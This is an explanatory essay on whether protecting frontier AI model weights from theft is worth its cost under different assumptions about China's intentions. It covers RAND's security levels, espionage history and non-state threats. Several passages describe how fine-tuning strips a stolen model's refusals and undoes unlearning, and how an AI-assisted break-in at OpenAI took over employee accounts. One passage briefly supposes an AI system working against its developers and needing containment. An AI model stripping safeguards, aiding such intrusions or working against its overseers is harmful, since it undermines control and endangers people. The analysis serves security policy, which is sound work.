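# Does protecting frontier AI models from theft pay off whatever China intends?

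## What is being protected, and from whom

A frontier AI model is one whose abilities match or come close to the best anyone has yet achieved. A few American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the strongest ones, and people in the field call these companies frontier labs. Training a model produces a very large file of numbers. Anyone who copies that file can run the model without paying for the training or getting the lab's permission. Labs can spend money to make copying harder, and in Washington the usual reason given for doing so is that China might copy the file.

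### The file

The numbers in the file are the model's weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes as "the parameters that determine how the model generates outputs". Training starts with more or less random values and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's answers. Anyone who wants the same abilities without the file has to repeat this process with comparable data, chips and skill.

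That process is expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American policy research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By July 2026 the most expensive training run on record had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. These figures exclude most development spending. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final runs that produced released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Spending has grown since then, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure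 of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

All that money produces a file, which someone can copy without removing the original. The 175 billion weights of OpenAI's GPT-3, an older model, take up about 700 gigabytes, according to the statistics site Our World in Data. Today's models are much bigger, though the labs don't publish figures. In *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, on the forum LessWrong, an outsider guesses that one 2026 Anthropic model has ten trillion weights. If that is roughly right, and each weight takes one byte, the file is about ten terabytes. It would fit on a single large hard drive and take about 22 hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second line.

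Exfiltration means moving protected data out of the systems meant to hold it. The size of the weights file helps the defender, because a transfer that runs for most of a day is easier to notice than a stolen password. But a lab can't simply keep the weights locked away, because the model has to be on many machines at once to answer customers, and the lab's own researchers need to work with it. RAND counted five settings in which a lab has to protect a model, from the training run to installations at other organisations. It also counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked permanently.

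### What a thief needs, and what stays behind

RAND listed only two prerequisites for using stolen weights. One is the computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated to cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) in 2024. The other is the architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together. It is a small piece of information that many employees know, and a thief might work it out from the weights themselves. One could add engineers, because somebody has to write or adapt the software that spreads a model over many chips. A ten-terabyte model would need dozens of top-end chips just to load, so a hobbyist with the file might get little from it, while a Chinese AI company or a government agency could use it. Serving millions of users, or running thousands of copies as automated researchers, would take data centres.

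A thief with the chips to run the model could also use it without the lab's safeguards. Labs filter the questions and answers of a public model, and their staff watch for abuse and close accounts. None of this applies to someone running a private copy. The thief might take the filtering software too, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that anyone holding the weights can "trivially disable or bypass" it.

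Labs also train models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a biological weapon, and a stolen copy keeps those refusals. But a thief can remove them by fine-tuning, a short round of further training on new examples that costs a tiny fraction of the original run. Researchers have tried to make models resist this, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites work that undid the resistance with fewer than 100 examples. "Unlearning" is supposed to delete hazardous knowledge from a model, but fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading versions of it, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Even where the deletion holds, a user can supply the missing knowledge to a capable model in a prompt. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data from the start looks more robust. Still, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI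 Model Risk Management* (2026) takes the general position that enough fine-tuning undoes any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make the job tedious.

This evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the file for anyone to download. A stolen model is technically in the same position, but it may not spread as widely. An intelligence service would probably keep the copy to itself, whereas a criminal or an angry employee might post it online, and after that nobody could recall it.

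### The know-how

A thief might prefer to steal the methods rather than the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the study of weights, uses the term "algorithmic insights" for novel techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These include new model architectures, better ways of cleaning training data, and tricks that make a finished model cheaper to run. Through such advances, the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

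Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, but only that model. To use a stolen insight, the thief needs chips, data and engineers, but can then apply it to every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rival who obtained the method before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but could have made every language model it trained more usable. Epoch AI's figures on OpenAI's spending also suggest that insights are worth stealing, because if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer can avoid much of the expense.

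Insights are also much harder to protect than weights. A lab can keep its weights on a limited number of guarded servers, but an important technique may be just a few lines of pseudocode, recorded in chat messages and design documents and known to everyone who has used it. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that some of the most valuable insights could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. A lab may therefore reasonably protect the two to different standards, and strong security for its weights is little evidence that its insights are safe.

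### Five grades of attacker

How much protection a model needs depends on who is trying to steal it. RAND graded attacks by the resources behind them, from OC1 to OC5 (OC stands for "operational capacity"), and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the grade of attack a system can withstand. The measures range from multifactor logins at the lowest level to completely isolated networks at the highest, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

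| Attack | People and time | Budget, up to | Head start | Typical attackers | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill, several days | $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hackers | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking tools | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups on low-priority jobs | SL2: can likely thwart most opportunistic professional efforts |
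| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider with far fewer resources | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for the insider, legitimate access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | SL3: can likely thwart crime syndicates or insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied expertise, one year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and other state resources | Many foreign intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups | SL4: can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber powers |
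| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states put first | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations by those states |

The scale grades operations, so one country can appear in more than one row. RAND estimated that a top cyber power can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. China would presumably have to choose whether to use one of those few on American weights. Insiders share a row with crime syndicates only because stopping either takes about the same investment. The protection claimed for each security level also weakens towards the top, from "can likely thwart" to "could plausibly be claimed to thwart". In 2024 RAND judged that no lab could yet reach SL5, but Thiergart, Tzfati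 and colleagues (2026) have since drafted a standard for it in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

### Where the scale comes from

These levels rest on expert opinion. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies and the others mostly security specialists from government and industry. They then compiled 38 attack vectors, distinct techniques that could bring a thief closer to the weights. These include unpatched software, bribery, planted job candidates and a military takeover of the building. RAND generally listed a technique if it could find a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented thought the technique new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret.

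The experts rated how feasible each technique was for each grade of attacker, from 1 to 5, assuming the victim was an average technology company with ordinary security. Many answers were verbal, and most experts commented on only a minority of the techniques, so RAND summarised the answers as what it called a conceptual "center of mass". It then assigned defences against each technique to the lowest security level whose matching attackers scored above 1.

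Ratings like these are useful for sorting threats. For instance, eight techniques are probably beyond criminals and insiders but within reach of states, so a lab worried only about criminals can set those aside. The ratings don't give the probability that somebody will steal a model. An attack counted as a success if it merely helped the thief, and nobody tested the finished levels against real attacks on a real lab. The ratings also describe 2024, and RAND warned that feasibility could change substantially. RAND thought it was more likely to have underrated the threat than overrated it, because the best state operations seldom come to light.

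The experts largely agreed about the weaker attackers and about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5, so their evidence is weakest for the measures that cost the most. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, which would make the top two levels mostly a waste. Others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, in which case SL5 can't provide the protection it is meant to.

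### The question

Much of the American case for lab security concerns Chinese theft. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese firms of extracting the abilities of American models by distillation (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). Distillation means training a model on another model's answers, and it doesn't require the weights. Two months later the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese AI models, found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models.

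Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, takes the argument further, saying that the theft of an AI system that could do research by itself would wipe out the American lead and the time labs might have used to make such systems safe. Harjas concludes that the United States shouldn't let its labs develop more advanced models until they can keep out a state's hackers. But one of the essay's main examples is a July 2026 break-in at OpenAI by a cybersecurity startup, Hacktron, which took over two employee accounts. If a startup can break in, many people with no connection to Beijing can too.

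The premise about China may be wrong, or half wrong. China's leaders might sincerely want to limit catastrophic risks from AI and keep their promises about it, or they might want that while their own agencies go on stealing. Some of the case for security should survive either way, because crime syndicates and disgruntled engineers are threats whatever Beijing intends. The argument for SL5 depends much more on what governments want, because that level exists to stop a few operations by a few governments.

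Security takes money for guards, hardware and specialist staff, and it slows research when safer procedures take longer. Labs may also lose researchers they need, many of them foreign, if vetting and travel rules keep them out or drive them away. RAND didn't try to weigh these drawbacks against the benefits. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the experts they consulted mostly agreed that strong security was necessary and expensive, but disagreed over whether it was worth the expense. The answer may differ by security level. For insights, the two lowest levels are close to what careful companies do anyway, while the two highest would change a lab's daily operations.

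## Setting the test: three kinds of Chinese intent

Testing whether lab security pays off whatever China intends requires first listing what China might intend. Three cases cover most of the positions people hold.

In the racing case, Beijing wants to overtake the United States in AI and gives safety agreements little weight. In the partner case, Beijing wants to limit catastrophic AI risks, such as engineered pandemics or AI systems that escape human control. It keeps its promises on those risks, though it still competes with the United States commercially and militarily. In the mixed case, China's leaders want limits on catastrophic risk while its agencies or companies keep stealing.

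In the racing case, China's intelligence services would try to steal a model whenever they expected the gain to outweigh the resources required and the consequences of exposure. As models became more valuable, the services would grow more willing to use one of their few OC5 operations on a lab.

The partner case is less simple because a government can keep every promise it has made about catastrophic risk and still steal a model it never promised to leave alone. It might even steal for safety reasons, since a copy would show Beijing what the Americans had built and whether they were being honest about it. The amount of theft therefore depends on what the promises cover. The most useful version for testing security measures is the most generous one, in which the Chinese state doesn't try to steal weights at all. If a measure earns back its cost under that assumption, the case for it doesn't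 depend on Chinese state theft.

The mixed case predicts steady, ordinary theft at OC3 and OC4. It's harder to say whether it predicts OC5 operations, which would presumably need the leaders' approval. A complaint from Washington might help if the leaders don't know what their agencies are doing, but it would achieve little if they know and see no contradiction.

### Sincerity and spying

Whether Beijing is sincere about a shared danger and whether it refrains from espionage are separate questions, so judging its sincerity isn't enough to pick the right case. The diplomats who negotiate often have little contact with the intelligence services that collect, and a government that really fears what another country is building has more reason to spy on it. A government with no interest in safety, meanwhile, may leave foreign labs alone if it expects punishment or if its own models are good enough.

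The Soviet Union is the best-known example of an ally that spied. From 1941 it fought Germany alongside Britain and then the United States, and few people doubt that Stalin wanted Germany beaten. Meanwhile, Soviet intelligence had sources inside the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to the Los Alamos laboratory with a British team, handed over a description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, separately passed on information about the same design. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of the American one, and historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviets a year or two. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later testified that within about two weeks of taking charge he regarded Russia as the enemy and ran the project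 on that basis, but Soviet spies still obtained its secrets.

The wartime alliance is an imperfect precedent for a partnership on AI risk, though. The allies' common aim was to defeat Germany, and Moscow had made no promise about the bomb, which the Americans and British were hiding from it. The 1970s are a closer precedent. In 1972 the two superpowers signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim agreement capping their long-range missiles, because both wanted to lower the risk of nuclear war. Moscow largely kept to the missile caps. Meanwhile the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, ran a large programme to steal Western technology. Western governments learned its extent in 1981, when KGB officer Vladimir Vetrov began giving France thousands of documents about it. Also in 1972, Moscow signed the convention banning biological weapons, then broke it by secretly building an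 enormous biological weapons programme.

Friendly democracies also spy on each other. Jonathan Pollard, an American naval analyst, passed classified documents to Israel until his arrest in 1985. Documents leaked in 2013 indicated that the American NSA had monitored the phone of Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor. The closest parallel to the theft of AI models comes from France. Pierre Marion, who ran the country's foreign intelligence service in the early 1980s, later acknowledged setting up a unit to collect technological and business secrets, including from American companies. He justified this by saying that France and the United States were political allies but technological competitors. Officials in Beijing could reason the same way, seeing loss of control over AI as a common danger and OpenAI as a commercial rival.

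These cases show that sincere partners sometimes steal. They don't show how often, because successful spying often stays secret and restraint leaves hardly any trace. Still, if we became convinced that Xi Jinping was deeply worried about AI, we would have learned little about whether Chinese hackers will break into Anthropic.

### The 2015 pledge

The United States and China have already tried an agreement on theft. On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property through computer networks to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also agreed to hold regular high-level talks on cybercrime and set up a hotline. In 2014, Washington had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and in the weeks before the summit the press reported that Washington was preparing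 sanctions.

The promise covered only hacking for commercial gain. It left each side free to spy for national security, and it didn't cover theft by a bribed employee with a hard drive. Frontier AI has both military and commercial uses, so a ban on purely commercial theft is hard to apply to it. A Chinese service that stole a frontier model for the army wouldn't have broken the promise, and one that stole a model for a Chinese company could have claimed a military purpose.

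The security firm CrowdStrike reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government tried to break into seven technology and pharmaceutical companies in the three weeks after the announcement, starting the next day. In June 2016 another security firm, FireEye, published a study of 72 groups it suspected of operating from China, and found that their successful break-ins had dropped by around 90 per cent in two years. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and 13 of the groups had broken into corporate networks since the pledge. FireEye credited several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hacking and the American threats. It also thought the remaining operations had become more focused, so some of the drop may reflect better concealment.

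The improvement didn't last. In late 2018 a senior NSA official said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. That December the Justice Department charged two hackers it linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, with a long campaign against technology companies and their suppliers. The usual view today is that the pledge helped produce a real but temporary lull, after which the hacking moved from the army to the ministry and its contractors, who were more skilful.

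This history fits more than one of the cases. A racing China that feared sanctions would have behaved much like this, and so would a mixed China whose leaders had restrained the army for a while. The history suggests that threats can reduce theft for a time, even when nobody's deeper aims have changed, but it gives little support to the idea that a promise alone can end theft.

### What is known about intent in 2026

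Eleven years to the day after the Obama–Xi announcement, Xi finished another state visit to Washington, and this time the agreement concerned AI. According to the Chinese account, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the two sides agreed to establish a China–US AI Dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. They had held the first exchange during trade talks earlier in the month of Xi's visit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

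The American version comes from a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). It is nearly identical to the Chinese one, but it sets the next exchange "by" November instead of "in" November and uses the term "super intelligence". The White House reported that both sides had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese ministry kept to "AI". Neither version of the AI agreement mentions theft, model weights or espionage. The American accusations of distillation date from the same month, so the two governments were opening a safety channel while quarrelling about copying.

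Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel for, or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had pushed for the channel, was more specific about the talks. In a 10 November speech quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them.

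Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on November 19, but it's less certain that the AI Dialogue took place. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, an account from the state news agency Xinhua, Xiong (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and ensure that it always stays under human control. Bessent announced afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither account mentions a session of the AI Dialogue. The officials may have met separately, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. The military understanding extends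 one that Xi reached with Joe Biden in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how the new understanding would work in practice.

People who take Beijing's concern seriously see a trend in these events. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argued in 2024 that AI safety was quickly becoming a higher priority for Beijing, though it was still closely tied to competition with the United States. Sheehan's evidence included public warnings from some of China's most respected computer scientists and a Communist Party decision that summer calling for a system to oversee AI safety. On this reading, the dialogue, the channel and Xi's words in Shenzhen continue that trend. Wang Zichen of the Center for China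 and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, took a similar view of the September summit as a whole. In ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), Wang interprets its emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an attempt to make stability last.

Doubters think the same events commit China to very little. Xi can call for human control of AI without slowing a single Chinese laboratory. At the two governments' official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese side complained about American restrictions on its technology, which makes it easy to suspect that Beijing values such meetings mainly as a way to get better chips. After an earlier Trump–Xi summit, in May 2026, the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that the strategic competition was unchanged and that future contacts would focus on managing tensions and testing commitments. That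 judgement wasn't specifically about AI. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists consulted by Stanford's DigiChina project were less dismissive of the same summit, but they were also unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

The thin results are weaker evidence against Beijing's sincerity than they look, because Washington didn't want much more. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). That same week, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips. A sincere China and a reluctant United States might have reached the same agreement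 as two governments that both wanted a good headline.

Actions with a real downside for Beijing would be stronger evidence of its intent. If Beijing used the channel to report an embarrassing accident at a Chinese lab, or let foreigners check a limit on its own training runs, the racing case would become harder to believe. The published terms of September and November commit neither government to anything like that. Even if Beijing took such steps, the mixed case would remain possible, because none of them would reveal what China's hackers were doing. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but that meeting is unlikely to settle the question for a lab deciding on its security budget.

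### What "pays off" can mean

When China's intent is unknown, the most ambitious claim for a security measure is that it is no-regret, meaning that its benefits exceed its costs in every case considered. Nobody would then need to know what Beijing wants before adopting it. The standard is demanding because a measure fails if it produces a net loss in even one case, however small the loss or unlikely the case. Requiring a second login step for staff who handle the model weights could plausibly pass, but moving all research onto isolated networks would be much less likely to.

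A weaker test would require only that a measure pay off on average, with the result in each case weighted by how likely that case is. A measure could waste some money in the partner case and still pass easily because it prevents a disaster in the racing case. But two people who agree about every cost and benefit may still disagree about whether to adopt the measure, because they have different views of Xi's intentions.

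A hedge is a measure taken to limit the loss if one's guess about the other side proves wrong. Fire insurance is a familiar example, since most owners don't regret paying for it in years when the house doesn't burn down. The strictest way to hedge is to compare the worst outcome with the measure to the worst outcome without it, and choose the less bad one. This avoids arguing over probabilities, but the choice then depends heavily on which disasters one considers. If theft is the only one, almost any spending on security looks justified. If one also considers the collapse of an agreement that would have prevented a catastrophe, a measure that made the collapse more likely could be the riskier choice.

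People often argue for a hedge and then describe it as no-regret. "We don't know what China wants, so we should protect the weights" may be good advice, but it is an argument for a hedge, because the money could turn out to have been wasted. Protecting the weights is no-regret only if it is worth the money whatever China wants. The difference hardly matters for cheap measures, but for SL5 it could amount to billions of dollars and months of research. A lab that buys SL5 as a hedge should admit that in the partner case it may be paying for protection it doesn't need.

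All of these standards also have to apply to one step up in security at a time. Comparing SL5 with no security would overstate its value, because SL5 would get credit for stopping every amateur and criminal whom SL2 or SL3 would have stopped for much less money. SL5 should be judged by what it adds to SL4, and in which cases.

### Arguments that don't depend on China

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an early form of the no-regret argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter on security is mostly about China and assumes something close to the racing case. But Aschenbrenner adds that securing weights is critical "even besides national competition". A terrorist group or a rogue state could steal a model too, and any new weapons the model helped to design could spread to dozens of governments. Good security would also help developers contain an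 AI system that was working against them, for example by keeping it on an air-gapped cluster, with no outside network connection, while they tested it.

Neither of those reasons depends on Beijing's intentions, so both hold in the partner case, but they don't justify equal amounts of security. Using a scale from 0 to 4 published by Google DeepMind, Aschenbrenner estimates that defending against well-resourced terrorists and cybercriminals would require about level 1.5, and defending against countries like North Korea would require level 3. Level 4 would be needed to have even a chance against a priority operation by the most capable states. The measures he recommends, including air-gapped data centres guarded like military bases and research offices built to handle state secrets, belong at the top of that scale.

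The argument for paying for the top security measures relies on the race with China. To the objection that such security would slow the labs down, Aschenbrenner replies that the United States would do better to keep 90 per cent of its speed than to have everything stolen. That is a strong reply if China would otherwise steal everything. It is much weaker if China is a partner, and the top measures would then have to be justified by the threat from other attackers or the need to contain dangerous AI. Containment might justify an air gap around some experiments, but it is much less clear that it could justify one around every data centre that serves customers.

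Timing also helps the case for hedging. The infrastructure to protect weights from a leading state probably takes years to build, and Aschenbrenner expected Chinese espionage to intensify as Beijing came to understand what AI could do. A lab that starts work in December 2026 therefore has to guess at China's intentions some years from now, which could follow a change of policy in Washington or Beijing. Even an excellent reading of Xi's present views would only partly predict those intentions.

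The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes a more cautious rule in a 2026 report on AI systems that carry out AI research. IFP accepts that nobody knows how much such systems will speed up progress, and recommends near-term policies that have some upside even if the feared development never comes. Its 23 proposals include agreeing on guidelines for protecting model weights from theft and testing those guidelines in a government facility. Another proposal is to use the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid AI progress, so IFP evidently sees no need to choose between security and talks.

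IFP wrote its rule for uncertainty about technology, but it also applies to uncertainty about China. The rule is looser than a no-regret test, because a policy can have some upside and still cost more than it is worth. Elsewhere in the report, IFP asks that a policy impose low costs or deliver clear benefits if the danger proves unlikely, so a cheap measure can pass even if it proves slightly wasteful. Writing guidelines and building one prototype would pass easily. Rebuilding every frontier lab to SL5 isn't cheap, so in the partner case it would have to deliver clear benefits by stopping someone other than the Chinese state.

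## Counting the attackers other than the Chinese state

Even if Beijing were a sincere partner and its intelligence services left American weights alone, the labs would still have to defend against other governments, criminals, competitors and their own employees. Since the summer of 2026 they have also had to worry about their own AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The security budget depends mostly on which of these attackers can mount OC4 or OC5 operations, because SL3 should be enough for the rest.

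### Other governments

Russia is the most serious of these attackers. In December 2020 the security firm FireEye discovered a back door in an update to SolarWinds' network software, and the American government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. About 18,000 customers received the update, and the SVR used it to enter nine American federal agencies and about 100 companies. In November 2023 the SVR got into Microsoft's corporate email by guessing the password of an old test account that had no second login step. Microsoft didn't notice until January 2024, and in March it said the intruders had since reached some of its source code. An operation on the scale of SolarWinds is at least OC4, and Russia is one of the few countries that could plausibly manage OC5. It also has a motive to steal models, because its AI companies are far behind and sanctions make it hard for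 them to buy the chips they need to catch up.

North Korea steals mainly for money. The FBI blamed it for taking about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. The North Korean state also gets its citizens hired as remote programmers at Western companies under false identities, and in 2024 the security-training firm KnowBe4 found that it had hired one. A lab could therefore face both North Korean hackers and North Korean job applicants.

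Both governments can pay for good tools. Chris Canal runs EquiStamp, a company that tests AI models, and sometimes needs information about zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's makers. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, he says that one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the prices. At those prices, an OC3 group with $1 million could buy at least ten, but an OC2 attacker with $10,000 couldn't buy one.

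Iran's hackers are persistent, though specialists usually rate them below Russia's. In 2018 American prosecutors charged nine Iranians with stealing more than 31 terabytes of data from hundreds of universities, partly for the Revolutionary Guards. That is about three times the guessed size of a current frontier model, though the alleged thefts took several years and involved many victims.

There is no public case of any of these three governments trying to steal frontier weights, so the argument rests on ability and motive, but it's still fairly strong. A country without the chips to train a frontier model can't do much with stolen know-how, but it could probably find the few dozen chips needed to run a stolen model. Smaller powers would therefore want the weights themselves. France's collection of American business secrets in the 1980s suggests that some friendly governments might want them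 too.

### Criminals

RAND put crime syndicates at OC3. They could ransom stolen weights or sell them, but neither would be easy. A lab that paid couldn't be sure the thieves had deleted every copy, and few buyers have the hardware to run a ten-terabyte model. Some gangs aren't driven only by profit, though. Lapsus$, a group that included several teenagers, stole files from the chip designer Nvidia in February 2022, and its demands included that Nvidia make its graphics drivers open source. A gang like that might publish a frontier model just to show that it could.

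For now, criminals seem to prefer stealing access to AI models. They take a company's credentials for a commercial model and sell the use of them, while the company gets the bill. Security firms call this LLMJacking. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and some victims' bills reached $1 million before anyone cut the thieves off, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. As long as this is profitable, gangs have little reason to attempt the harder job of copying a model's weights and finding chips to run them.

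Thieves who are after access can still come across weights. Fireworks AI runs models for more than 10,000 customers, and on 6 October 2026 it discovered that a well-known criminal group had broken in and stolen credentials. Later that month, intruders got in again through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. They reached data that included unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers, according to 杨 (2026) in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, published on the Chinese technology site DoNews. Fireworks isn't a frontier lab, and its customers' unfinished models are presumably far less valuable than a GPT or a Claude. But frontier labs also depend on outside cloud companies, and a profit-seeking gang reached these weights through one.

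In an older case, from October 2022, someone broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company that sold AI-generated stories and pictures. The company admitted losing proprietary software, and people were soon passing its image model around on file-sharing networks. NovelAI had nothing like a lab's security team, so the case is better evidence of what thieves will do with a model than of whether they could get one from Google.

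### How cheap a break-in has become

RAND tied its grades to the budgets and staff that attackers needed in 2024, and AI has since let attackers do more with both. The startup Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI in July 2026 is a good example because the team has published its timeline. The team was looking for flaws to report, and *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how they did it.

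The researchers began on 23 July with the software behind OpenAI's public help forum. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, found that the software's image-processing library was missing some security fixes. The researchers used this to build an attack that worked on their own copy of the forum but failed on OpenAI's, which had an extra memory protection. The next day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which quickly found a way around the protection, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude*. Deutscher dates these events to June, but Hacktron's hour-by-hour log places them in July.

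By the morning of 25 July the team controlled the forum. A second flaw, in the login system that the forum shared with OpenAI's other services, then let them take over the ChatGPT accounts of employees who had logged in there. Some employees had linked those accounts to OpenAI's internal code. The team used one such employee's coding assistant to propose a single harmless change in the main repository, then stopped. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the team's first report and later paid them $6,500.

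*Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the whole operation took less than 72 hours and cost less than $3,000 in AI usage. By time and money, that is RAND's OC2 level at most, although three specialists who had spent a few months studying AI companies are a stronger team than the one capable person RAND assumes.

Hacktron reached staff accounts and source code. Deutscher quotes people who told the Wall Street Journal that the repository held OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets", so an attacker might have stolen years of know-how. The accounts could also have led to employees' email and Slack messages, but the team avoided reading anything sensitive. Their timeline shows no access to the systems that store weights. To steal the weights, an attacker would have had to get from the code to those systems and then move terabytes out unnoticed.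 The episode is therefore strong evidence that OpenAI's insights were badly exposed, but only weak evidence about its weights. In November OpenAI announced that Hacktron would help it test its connections to outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026).

AI is also helping people with much less skill. BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* describes an investigation by OALABS Research into an amateur whose AI agents did nearly all the work. Defenders have the same tools. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, argues that companies can make the internet more secure than ever if they use AI to find and fix their own weaknesses now. His position gives him an interest in that being true, but he may well be right. Meanwhile, a lab can't assume that an attacker with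 $10,000 is limited to what that sum bought in 2024.

### Insiders, and the competitors who hire them

The two best-known leaks of language model weights both started with an insider, someone who had legitimate access to a copy. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, then one of the better models of its size, to researchers who applied for it. About a week later someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model from the French company Mistral to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked it.

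Neither leak did much visible damage. Meta released LLaMA's successor to the public that July anyway, and the Mistral model was an old one. The leakers don't seem to have wanted money, which weakens any defence that assumes thieves weigh profit against risk. Outside partners can also give unauthorised people access to a model without leaking its files. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a model called Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. Bloomberg reported the same month that a few members of a private online group were using it through the systems of one of Anthropic's contractors. Such access is a much smaller loss than theft of the model's weights.

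Insiders who act for gain have mostly taken know-how. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than two thousand pages about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. Ding pasted the material into a notes program on a work laptop and turned the notes into PDFs, which helped Ding avoid immediate detection. During those months, Ding was discussing a job as technology chief of one Chinese startup and founding another. At one point, while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office to make it look as if Ding was at work.

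In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Economic espionage requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, but prosecutors don't have to show that the government asked for it. Ding looks more like an entrepreneur hoping for official backing than an agent following orders. A promise from Beijing to stop stealing might not have stopped him, so a lab in the partner case would still need to catch people like him.

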